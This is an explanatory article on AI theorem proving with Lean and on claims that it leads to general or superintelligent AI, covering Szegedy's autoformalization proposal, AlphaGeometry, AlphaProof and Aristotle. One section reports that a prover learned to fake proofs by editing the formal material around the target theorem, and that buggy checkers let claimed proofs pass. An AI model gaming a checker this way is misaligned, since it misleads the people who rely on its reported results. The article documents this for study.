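# AI builders who present theorem proving as a path to general intelligence or superintelligence

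## How do machines prove theorems, and what could it mean for this to lead to general intelligence?

AI theorem proving is the use of artificial intelligence to find mathematical proofs, usually in a form that a computer can check step by step. Google DeepMind and start-ups such as Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc work on it, and general language models now do it too. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

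Some of the people who build these systems see the work as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at most of them. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, argued for such a path in 2020, and DeepMind and Harmonic have since made statements of their own. If the builders are right, research that looks like harmless mathematics also brings forward whatever dangers come with more capable AI.

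### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols, and they skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a precise language with fixed rules so that a computer can check it. People write and check these proofs in software called proof assistants, and the one most AI systems now use is Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean definitions and theorems that anyone can reuse.

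Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. The Berlin research institute ZIB (2024) uses it to introduce Lean to beginners, and a compact proof looks like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨s + t, by rw [hs, ht]; ring⟩
```

The top line is the statement that, for any integers a and b, if a is even (an assumption labeled `ha`) and b is even (`hb`), then a + b is even. The proof follows the word `by`. Mathlib defines a number n as even when n = r + r for some r, so the assumption about a gives a number s with a = s + s, and the assumption about b gives a number t with b = t + t. The last line gives s + t as the number that, added to itself, equals a + b. To check this equation, the command `rw` replaces a and b with s + s and t + t, and `ring` confirms by ordinary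 algebra that both sides are equal. Lean then accepts the theorem because nothing remains to prove.

Suppose the author offers s instead of s + t. The leftover equation becomes (s + s) + (t + t) = s + s, which is false unless t is zero, and Lean stops with an error. If the author changes the statement so that b is odd, the theorem is false and no sequence of commands will prove it. An author who is stuck can type `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, but Lean then flags the theorem as incomplete. A separate command lists every assumption on which a theorem rests. It reveals a `sorry` hidden in an earlier result and, as the developers of Lean explain in its reference manual, any extra axiom that an author has added.

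A bug in a command such as `ring` does little harm, because any proof the command produces must still pass the kernel, the small core program that decides whether to accept it.

### Why a checker matters for training

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, and the hard part is often the reward, because somebody or something has to judge each attempt. When Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT in 2025 to work on a problem in optimization theory that had been open for 42 years, the model kept giving him wrong proofs with useful pieces in them. Ryu read each answer, kept the correct parts and fed them back. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine for its article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours, but no one can train a model on millions of attempts by checking each one this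 way.

Lean does the same job automatically and at little cost. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which treats a proof rather like a board game. The position is the current list of assumptions and goals, and each command is a move that changes it. In the example above, the first move adds the number s and the fact that a = s + s to the list. The system earns a reward when the checker accepts a finished proof. It can therefore attempt a problem many times, learn from the few attempts that succeed, and go on to harder problems without a human grader. It also needs no human proofs to imitate, provided that it sometimes succeeds on its own.

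The reward is also hard, though not impossible, to fool. A language model that grades prose proofs may approve an argument because it looks convincing, and Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls Lean a far more stringent test for that reason. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a system that was at first rewarded when its code was valid Lean and the target theorem was unchanged, but was free to edit the formal material around the theorem. The system learned to produce fake proofs that passed, and a stricter inspection largely stopped this. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success although the kernel had checked no proof. At least three proofs claimed for another system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, depended on this bug.

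In both cases the fault was in the software around the kernel, and programmers could find and fix it. Still, training will tend to produce proofs that exploit such gaps, since a fake proof earns the same reward as a real one for less work. Lean's developers therefore put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead in their manual. For high-stakes cases, they recommend a separate tool that rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem proved with the theorem requested.

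### Where the formal problems come from

A checker needs formal statements, but most mathematics exists only in prose. Translating a single proof by hand can take months or even years, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, partly because the translator has to supply everything the original left out. Shafto's *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* gives an example in which the formal version of one theorem involves 39 definitions and lemmas (auxiliary results), while the entire original paper states 19. So the formal data on which a prover could train is tiny compared with the prose on which language models train. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its prover AlphaProof, it named training data as one of the limits on AI in mathematics.

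Builders try to overcome this shortage with autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. The simpler version translates only the problems. A language model turns textbook and contest exercises into Lean statements, software filters out the unusable ones, and the prover has to find the proofs itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes AlphaProof's use of the method as "a data-generation engine". A more ambitious version translates complete proofs. Math Inc gave its system Gauss only a research paper on the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, and Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, which have since passed verification. The company's Auguste Poiroux told Scientific American that this would not yet work for many areas of mathematics, because Lean still lacks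 the building blocks.

### What the checker leaves open

Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended.

A small translation error can make the formal statement differ from the original problem. For example, an even number minus an odd number is always odd. Suppose a translator writes this in Lean for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of integers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 comes out as 0, which is even. The formal statement is now false, and a prover's failure to prove it is not evidence that it would fail on the original problem. Other errors make a problem too easy. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the proof takes one line. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on some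 10,000 problems in five widely used test collections and their variants. They got 4,833 warnings, many of them possibly harmless or repeated across copies of the same collection, but 398 came with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong. On corrected problems, the scores of existing provers rose in some cases and fell in others.

Such errors matter less in training than when people rely on the result. A mistranslated exercise is often still an exercise, and proving it correctly is still practice. When people rely on the result, somebody has to read the statement, which *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out is a much smaller task than reading the proof. Nobody had to read through the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof. Faisal (2026) reported in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* that the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for both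 the statement and the proof. Both had to be correct for the result to be a proof of what Riemann conjectured.

The same gap limits the method's use outside mathematics. The reliable, easily computed reward exists only where someone has already turned the goal into a precise statement. That is feasible for "prove this theorem", but nobody knows how to do it for "write a fair employment contract".

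### Four things that "a path to general intelligence" can mean

Builders who call theorem proving a path to general intelligence may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

The most modest view treats mathematics as a *test*. Proofs require demanding reasoning, so a machine's success at them indicates how well it reasons. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaProof, begins in this vein, describing complex reasoning as a long-standing goal of AI and mathematics as the epitome of such reasoning. Success on the test wouldn't show that work on proofs makes a machine better at anything else. The test can also mislead. People once took chess for a mark of general intelligence, until programs that could only play chess mastered it. The worry that contest mathematics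 is equally narrow has lost some of its force. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students, and Quanta Magazine reports that by February 2026 AI models had solved more than half of ten research-level questions. These results still don't show how well the models reason outside mathematics.

Someone who regards mathematics as a *training ground* makes a stronger claim, that practice at proofs improves performance on other kinds of task. This is called transfer. Harmonic's founders, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, believe that a focus on mathematics can produce AI with strong general reasoning, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. The idea is somewhat plausible, because a proof is a long chain of steps in which one error invalidates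 the whole, and a model that learns to avoid such errors might also avoid them in medicine or engineering. But it might also learn habits that work only in Lean. Researchers can find out by training a model on proofs and comparing its performance before and after on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

A prover could instead serve as a specialized *component* of a larger system that has the general ability. For instance, a language model could draft a program and send the prover the parts that can be proved. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested partly because people now think the key to general intelligence is combining machine learning, which supplies insights, with mathematics, which makes them precise. On this view, theorem proving matters for AGI, but developers still have to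 build the rest of the system.

The boldest claim is that theorem proving is a *sufficient route* to general intelligence, meaning that a prover improved far enough would become generally intelligent with nothing else added. *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes close to this claim. Its author has no doubt that artificial mathematicians would be "thinking machines" and can't see where the limits of such thought would lie. The obvious objection is that much of what people think about has no formal version. Shafto, who runs a mathematics programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, says theory in behavioural science is so undeveloped that it isn't clear what one would formalize. A defender can answer that the machine would learn to turn loose language into precise statements, and Szegedy made autoformalization central to his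 argument for a similar reason.

Harmonic's phrase "mathematical superintelligence" means AI whose mathematical abilities exceed those of humans. The phrase alone does not commit the company to any of the four.

### Why safety researchers disagree

Some people who worry about advanced AI want strong provers as soon as possible, because a proof is the one kind of assurance that a cleverer machine cannot fake. *Provably safe systems* (2023) bases a whole programme on this idea, in which chips would run an AI program only if it came with a proof of its safety. Part of this no longer looks remote. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data-compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Critics answer that whoever builds a strong prover also advances AI in general. The LessWrong post predicts "a broad set of unexpected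 capabilities" from such research and can't rule out that these will include machines that pursue goals in the real world. The critics can cite the builders themselves. Google DeepMind opened its announcement of AlphaProof with a sentence about AGI, and Harmonic advertises a combination of theorem proving and "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that safety researchers associate with AI that escapes human control. But neither remark shows that proving theorems makes a machine more capable elsewhere, which the critics' argument requires. The zlib case shows influence in the opposite direction, since that model had no special training in theorem proving and its skill came from general ability.

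## Why did Christian Szegedy expect a machine mathematician to become generally intelligent?

Christian Szegedy came to theorem proving from computer vision. At Google he helped invent Inception, an image-recognition network, and in 2016 he co-wrote DeepMath, which TWIML AI's *Christian Szegedy* calls the first demonstration that large neural networks are useful for large-scale theorem proving. In July 2020 he gave an invited talk at a conference on computer mathematics. The accompanying chapter, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020), opens the conference volume, *Intelligent Computer Mathematics* (Benzmüller and Miller, 2020). In it, he predicts that automated systems will rival humans in general reasoning "in the coming years", and that the fastest way to get there is to build a machine that reads and formalizes mathematics.

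### The argument, premise by premise

Szegedy counts as mathematical any reasoning that starts from fully formalized premises and follows fixed rules. This includes checking that a program is correct and working out what a physical model implies. This is close to a definition, and hard to object to as one. But he also writes in the chapter that mathematical reasoning "is about reasoning in general", which is a much broader claim. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge from a model is doing mathematics in Szegedy's sense. When she then considers whether the model leaves out something about the river, she is still reasoning, but without formal premises.

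Mathematics consists of many loosely connected areas, each with its own style of proof, and people spend years becoming expert in a few of them. A program engineered for one area therefore shows little about generality. If a system could learn any area it met, Szegedy would take that as a convincing demonstration of AGI, and he would expect it to cope with any science "as far as it can be formalized precisely". The argument has some merit, because algebra and probability differ enough that a system which mastered both would have shown that it can pick up unfamiliar ideas. However, in every area of mathematics a checker can tell whether a proof is right, which makes them all easy to train on. A biologist has to decide which experiment to run and whether to believe the result, and success across mathematics is weak evidence that a system could do either.

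Such a system needs material to learn from, and most of it exists only in prose, which people are slow to translate into formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres in ordinary space, took more than 20 person-years. In the slides for his talk, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (Szegedy, 2020), he explains why the system could not avoid this problem by copying AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered go and chess by playing against itself. A prover has no opponent to set the next challenge, as a go player does, so somebody must tell it which statements are worth proving, and nobody knows how to define "interesting". If it explored alone, it might also develop mathematics too alien for people to read or evaluate. Human papers help with both difficulties because they record what people thought worth proving, in terms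 that people understand.

An experiment by Szegedy's group at Google supports part of this. Szegedy reports that a prover trained to imitate human proofs proved 50% of the theorems in a test, while one that learned by trial and reward, without human proofs, proved 56%. Combining the two methods gave 60%. The prover that learned without human proofs still needed a stock of theorems that people had stated formally.

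The last premise is that reading and proving improve each other. A better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument, which lets the system translate looser text, and better translation supplies more statements to guide the prover. Szegedy concludes that a system that does both may be easier to build than one that does either alone. He offered this as a conjecture in 2020, conditional on someone getting this feedback loop started.

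### The condition "once formalized"

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion covers only what somebody can state precisely. For example, there is no agreed formal version of the question of what a patient means by "feeling odd". The natural reply is that autoformalization would remove this limit, and Szegedy encourages that reply by defining formalization broadly enough to include turning any informal description into code that a machine can run.

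A July 2019 draft of the chapter with the same title, Szegedy (2019), contains a good reason to doubt that a machine mathematician would become generally intelligent. Suppose a system tries to learn programming only from descriptions of what programs should do. If it misreads a description and writes the wrong program, it gets no signal of the mistake, because that description is its only record of what the user wanted. Szegedy speaks of the "seeming impossibility" of learning to program this way and turns to mathematics instead. A mistranslated theorem will often be false or trivial, and a prover has some chance of finding that out. In a subject with no theorems, Szegedy's system would lack the signal it needs to learn to formalize that subject.

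### What changed between the draft and the chapter

The draft is bolder than the published text, and the differences affect what one can fairly attribute to Szegedy.

| | July 2019 draft | 2020 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Machines will "surpass humans" in the next decade | Automated systems will "rival humans" in the coming years |
| Route | "a super-human mathematician first" | Automated mathematical reasoning, as the "fastest path" |
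| Sciences within reach | All, "once they are formalized precisely" | Any, "as far as it can be formalized precisely" |
| Machine with human-level mathematical reasoning | Autoformalization "enables" it in the next decade, and superhuman mathematicians and programmers could follow | Autoformalization "could enable" it in the next decade |
| Open-ended self-improvement | A stated aim of the design | Mentioned in passing |

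The chapter still forecasts general reasoning, but less strongly. Its timeline, "in the coming years", is if anything sooner than a decade. On the sciences, it replaces the draft's "once" with "as far as". "Once" implies that formalization is a matter of time, and Szegedy supports this in the draft by arguing that the better people understand a discipline, the more formally they can describe it, as has happened in physics and increasingly in biology. The chapter omits that passage, and "as far as" allows that some subjects may never be formalized.

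Self-improvement matters most to safety researchers. Szegedy's plainest statement on it is in the draft, where he wants a design generic enough that the system is free to "improve itself indefinitely". In the chapter he no longer sets this as the aim. He says that older provers cannot improve themselves in an open-ended way, that a weak first translator might fail to start such a process, and that a team of specialized agents might produce one.

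The chapter's conclusions are also more modest than its opening. They forecast a machine with human-level mathematical reasoning and a "general purpose reasoning module" for use in other AI systems. The prover would then be one component of a general system, and would not have to be generally intelligent itself.

### One theorem on its way through the system

The obvious design has a translator that turns sentences into formal statements and a prover that tests them. Translations that prove to be true, and not trivially so, become training data for the translator. Szegedy lists four ways in which this could fail:

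- The first translator is too weak to get the loop going.
- The system trains on its own mistranslations and gets steadily worse.
- The translator keeps producing incorrect statements that the prover can never verify, and progress stops.
- The system formalizes one area well and never crosses into another.

The last of these would most weaken the larger argument, which depends on a system that can learn any area. Szegedy also pointed out that papers rely on definitions in separate textbooks, use notation inconsistently and contain small mistakes that human readers easily correct. He thought direct translation was too brittle to work in practice and proposed aiming for an approximate translation instead.

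Suppose a textbook page states that the sum of two even numbers is even. The system takes in the page as an image, because Szegedy thought that plain text would lose too much of the formulas and diagrams. A translation network *a* turns the page *p* into a vector *a*(*p*), which is a list of numbers. A second network *e* turns any formal statement *F* into a vector *e*(*F*) of the same length, and is trained to give statements with similar meanings nearby vectors. The system uses *a*(*p*) as a guess at the vector of the theorem's formal version, without writing that version down.

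The search begins from facts that the system has already proved and applies rules that derive new true statements from old ones. From a = s + s and b = t + t it can derive a + b = (s + s) + (t + t), regroup the right-hand side as (s + t) + (s + t), and conclude that a + b is even. A third network chooses the rule and the earlier theorems to use at each step. It learns by reinforcement, and its reward grows as the search gets closer to any of the targets:

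reward(*F*) = − min over all pages *p* of ‖*e*(*F*) − *a*(*p*)‖

Most searches will miss their target. If one ends at "an even number times any integer is even", the training procedure treats that statement as the target, so the search still counts as a success. Szegedy borrowed this technique, hindsight experience replay, from robotics.

When a search ends close to *a*(*p*), its steps form a proof of the statement it reached, because every step was valid. If the statement is not trivial, the system pairs it with the page and retrains the translator on the pair, which should make its guesses for similar pages more accurate.

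The nearest true statement may not be the one in the text. "The sum of two odd numbers is even" is also true, uses almost the same words and could easily have a similar vector. If the system accepts it, the translator learns from a mismatched pair. Szegedy suggests discarding candidates that are suspiciously easy to prove or far too long, but neither test would catch this error. In the draft he calls the filtering step one of the "most critical and weakest" parts of the proposal.

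The problem has outlasted the design. Slides that the Topos Institute published in February 2026 list four challenges for large-scale autoformalization, and the first is "Is the formalization the same?" Szegedy has since suggested judging a translation by its long-term stability, an idea that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls very interesting to ponder in a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The idea is presumably that a wrong definition will eventually clash with the results that people try to build on it. That might work for heavily used definitions, but a theorem that nobody builds on could stay wrong indefinitely.

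### Language models took the direct route

Two years after the chapter, Szegedy helped show that direct translation worked better than he had expected. He co-wrote *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which tested Codex, a language model trained largely on computer code. The researchers gave Codex ten problems with their formal versions, then a new problem as text, and asked for a translation into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. They checked 150 translations of competition problems by hand and found that 38 (25.3%) were perfect.

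Codex's success rate varied by subject, from 17 out of 50 in number theory to 8 out of 50 in intermediate algebra. The most common fault, in 46 of the 150 problems, was failing to connect an informal concept with its formal counterpart. For instance, Codex often didn't link the phrase "the greatest possible value" to Isabelle's function for a maximum. But some of the successes took more than matching words. One Olympiad problem is to prove that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex correctly wrote this as a theorem stating that the existence of such a function leads to a contradiction.

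Codex had seen very little formal mathematics. One of the largest collections of Isabelle proofs would amount to less than 0.18% of its training data, and the web contains almost no examples of informal statements paired with formal ones. Model size also mattered. The researchers gave three versions of Google's PaLM a school problem about girls lining up in rows of eight with seven left over, and only the largest formalized it correctly.

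Wu and colleagues then trained a prover on the translated problems. The prover attempted them, Isabelle checked the attempts, and the researchers retrained the prover on the proofs that passed and repeated the process. Its success rate on MiniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. Translation therefore made the prover better, which confirms one half of Szegedy's loop. The experiment did not test the other half, because Codex learned nothing from the prover's proofs. DeepMind later translated problems on a far larger scale to train AlphaProof.

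A method that fails three times out of four is still brittle, so Szegedy's worry was reasonable. But the researchers didn't need page images, target vectors or guided exploration. They used a model that hadn't been trained for the task. Its ability to formalize came from broad training on text and code, whereas Szegedy had expected general ability to come from mathematics. He may already have been changing his mind in 2020, since the list of future ideas in his slides begins with training large models on all available mathematics and puts images last. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, credits large language models with much of the field's recent growth.

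### Which humans does "human-level" mean?

The mathematician Michael Harris objects to Szegedy's forecast of a "human level mathematical reasoning engine". In *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he asks which humans Szegedy has in mind and whether there is exactly one human level. If the standard is the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, nearly all mathematicians fall short of it, and if the standard is lower, the forecast is less impressive than it sounds. Harris suspects that Szegedy means a machine that equals and then defeats the medallists, as IBM's Deep Blue did with the world chess champion.

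Harris also doubts that proving theorems is the right thing to measure. He repeats a challenge from his colleague Jean-Michel Kantor, who asks whether a computer could have come up with the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional shapes, apart from proving it. Harris sees mathematics as the work of communities of people who talk to each other and ask what comes next.

Szegedy can answer the question about levels by naming a test, such as a set of open problems. The point about asking questions is harder for him to answer because he concedes it: he wants the machine to read human mathematics because nobody can tell it what is interesting. Such a system could outdo all the people whose papers it reads at proving theorems and still depend on them for what to prove, which would make it a strange but very useful kind of general intelligence.

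### From Google to Math Inc

Szegedy left Google after more than 12 years and co-founded Elon Musk's xAI, which builds general models. He then left xAI to work on formal mathematics. By December 2025 he was chief scientist of the start-up Morph Labs and founder of Math Inc, with a focus on "verified superintelligence", according to The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025).

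The September 2025 TWIML AI interview *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* presents formal proofs as a source of reliable training data for models that would surpass human scientists in specialized domains, and as a route to safer AI. In *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (The Information Bottleneck, 2026), Szegedy calls for a layer of machine-checked proof underneath all reasoning, so that people can trust a result without reading the proof. He hopes this will lead to verified software in place of apps that break.

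In 2020 Szegedy expected a machine to become generally intelligent by learning mathematics. In the interviews, mathematics instead provides training data and a way to check the work of systems whose general ability may come from elsewhere. Proof can still only support reasoning that somebody has formalized. Szegedy has a bet with François Chollet, an AI researcher and a co-author of DeepMath, that AI will reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which Faisal says mathematicians have certified, helps Szegedy's side, although the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with the model.

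Math Inc's main achievement so far is in autoformalization. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres is the densest in eight dimensions, and she and her collaborators then solved the problem in 24 dimensions. In March 2024, Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). The team wrote a detailed plan of the proof and worked through it piece by piece in Lean.

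Then Math Inc got in touch. Its system, Gauss, had filled 30 of the gaps that the team had marked with `sorry`, including a version of an integral that had held them up for months. According to the project's history on the Lean community website, the company later went quiet, and the team waited more than two months to learn why. In February 2026 Gauss completed the eight-dimensional proof. EPFL, Viazovska's university, announced in *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* that this last stretch took five days and the 24-dimensional proof took another two weeks. It puts the 24-dimensional proof at over 200,000 lines of Lean, though that figure may cover both dimensions.

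Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) describes this as the only formalization of a Fields Medal-winning result from this century. Two weeks is enormously less than the 20 person-years spent on the Kepler proof for spheres in three dimensions, and Szegedy predicted this kind of change. The comparison somewhat overstates Gauss's advantage, because the Kepler proof is a different and very long argument, and because Gauss started on dimension 24 after people had spent nearly two years on preparatory work in dimension 8. Viazovska and her collaborators had already found the proofs in both dimensions.

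## What did Google DeepMind and Harmonic build, and where do they say it leads?

In January 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, a plane geometry prover trained without human proofs. One of its creators, Yuhuai Wu, had worked with Szegedy on the Codex experiment. AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover for other branches of mathematics, followed in July. Harmonic, a start-up that Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded in 2023, built a competitor, Aristotle. All three systems did well on Olympiad problems, but differences in how they work affect how strong their success is as evidence about general intelligence.

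### AlphaGeometry

Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC. A symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry, first derives every fact it can. If the goal is not among them, a language model proposes an extra object, here D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can now use BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so their angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the model and the engine alternate until they complete the proof or reach a limit.

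The language model learned which points to add from proofs that no person had written. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated nearly a billion random sets of starting assumptions and ran the engine on each. They traced every conclusion back to the points its proof needed. If a point appeared in the proof but not in the theorem, it became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of them with added points. Most of these theorems lack the symmetry that people like, but the model still learned from them how to solve problems written by people. Szegedy had feared that a system exploring alone would produce mathematics too alien to use.

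AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, compared with 25.9 for the average gold medallist. The engine solved 14 alone and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) also solved 25 by adding points at random, with no neural network, so the language model may have mattered less than the gain from 18 to 25 suggested. They solved 28 with better rules for choosing points. They also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong.

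Their engine was about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, which presumably helped because it could test many bad guesses. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024), the mathematician Ngô Bảo Châu had already compared such problems to chess because there are few sensible moves at each step. AlphaGeometry's score is therefore weak evidence that its language model had learned to reason in any general way.

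In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe a second version that improved nearly every part of the system. They replaced the language model with one based on Gemini, DeepMind's general model, and made the engine over 300 times faster. They also extended the formal language to cover 88% of the Olympiad geometry problems set since 2000, up from 66%. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of the full set, compared with 54% for the original. Its language still could not express problems in three-dimensional geometry or algebra.

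### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof works in Lean, so in principle it can attempt any theorem someone can state there. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. *Nature* published the full method in November 2025.

Hubert and colleagues began with a fairly small neural network of 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They taught it to write plausible Lean by training it on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 single proof steps from Mathlib.

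AlphaProof then needed problems to train on. Unlike games of Go, which all start from an empty board, each theorem is a new starting position, and people have formalized relatively few. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the researchers used these to train a version of Gemini to translate problems. To improve the translator, they tested it on problems whose correct Lean version they already knew. A version of AlphaProof that used less computation then tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. When it succeeded, the researchers added the translation to the training data.

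Szegedy had predicted that a prover could improve a translator in this way, and the Codex experiment had not tested that half of his loop. But AlphaProof's loop depended on correct answers from people, so it did not solve his harder problem of judging a translation when no correct version exists.

The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. When tested on 50 Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly on the first attempt. Many of the 80 million statements are therefore probably mistranslations, but AlphaProof could still practise by proving or disproving them.

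To attempt a statement, AlphaProof searches through possible sequences of Lean commands. The network suggests commands and estimates how many steps remain. At each point the search picks the command *a* with the highest score, which in slightly simplified notation is:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (*n*(*a*) + 1)

The first term favors short proofs. If the search estimates that *k* steps remain, *Q*(*a*) is 0.99 to the power *k* − 1, which is 1 for one step and about 0.61 for 50 steps. In the second term, *P*(*a*) reflects the network's initial preference for the command, *N* is the number of times the search has tried any command from this position, and *n*(*a*) is the number of times it has tried this one. The second term shrinks as the search repeats a command, which pushes the search towards commands it has tried less. The factor *c* sets the balance between the two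 terms.

Some commands split a goal into parts, such as one case for even numbers and one for odd numbers, and a proof must cover all of them. The search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, since proving the easier parts doesn't prove the goal if the hardest one fails.

In the main training phase, AlphaProof tried to prove statements in half its attempts and to disprove them in the other half. The researchers trained it on the steps of results that Lean accepted and discarded the failures. A scheduling program favored problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed longer searches after failures. This phase took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day). Producing the translations took another 100,000 TPU days.

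For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after receiving the problem. Gemini writes variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. A program creates more by making small changes, bringing the total to hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem until it finds a proof of the original or runs out of time.

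Hubert and colleagues report how the share of past Olympiad problems solved, leaving out geometry, rises with computation:

| Average computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

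AlphaProof remained weak at combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging things, even with 360,000 times as much computation. Part of the cause may be the translator, which got only a third of the combinatorics problems right in the 50-problem test, so AlphaProof probably had fewer good combinatorics problems to practise on. This weakness meant that AlphaProof fell short of Szegedy's standard for generality, which was a system that could learn any area of mathematics it encountered.

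### Silver at the 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. AlphaProof's three solutions included the contest's hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved.

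The AI systems worked under different conditions from the human contestants. Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof needed two to three days of extra training for each problem it solved. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

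AlphaProof also had help from Gemini, a general model. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for instance "find all functions with this property". For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. Gemini had also supplied the practice problems and the variants, so the silver medal depended a good deal on general language ability. The result came from a combination of general and specialized systems, which somewhat supports treating provers as components.

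Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few university groups could afford such training and that days of computation per problem is too slow. They also note that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, while mathematicians doing research have to invent new ones. Giving AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting "remains a fascinating open research question", they write. That same difficulty led Szegedy to rely on human papers. AI in general has since moved well beyond contests. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis among several results from ten days in November.

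### How Aristotle differs

AlphaProof goes straight from a formal statement to a search for commands. Aristotle first writes a plan in ordinary language. The Harmonic Team (2025), in *Aristotle*, describe the procedure:

1. The model writes an informal proof.
2. It rearranges the proof into a series of lemmas, each with a short proof of its own.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects them if Lean reports errors.
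4. A search similar to AlphaProof's tries to prove the lemmas, and then the theorem with their help.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives a list of which lemmas succeeded and revises the plan.

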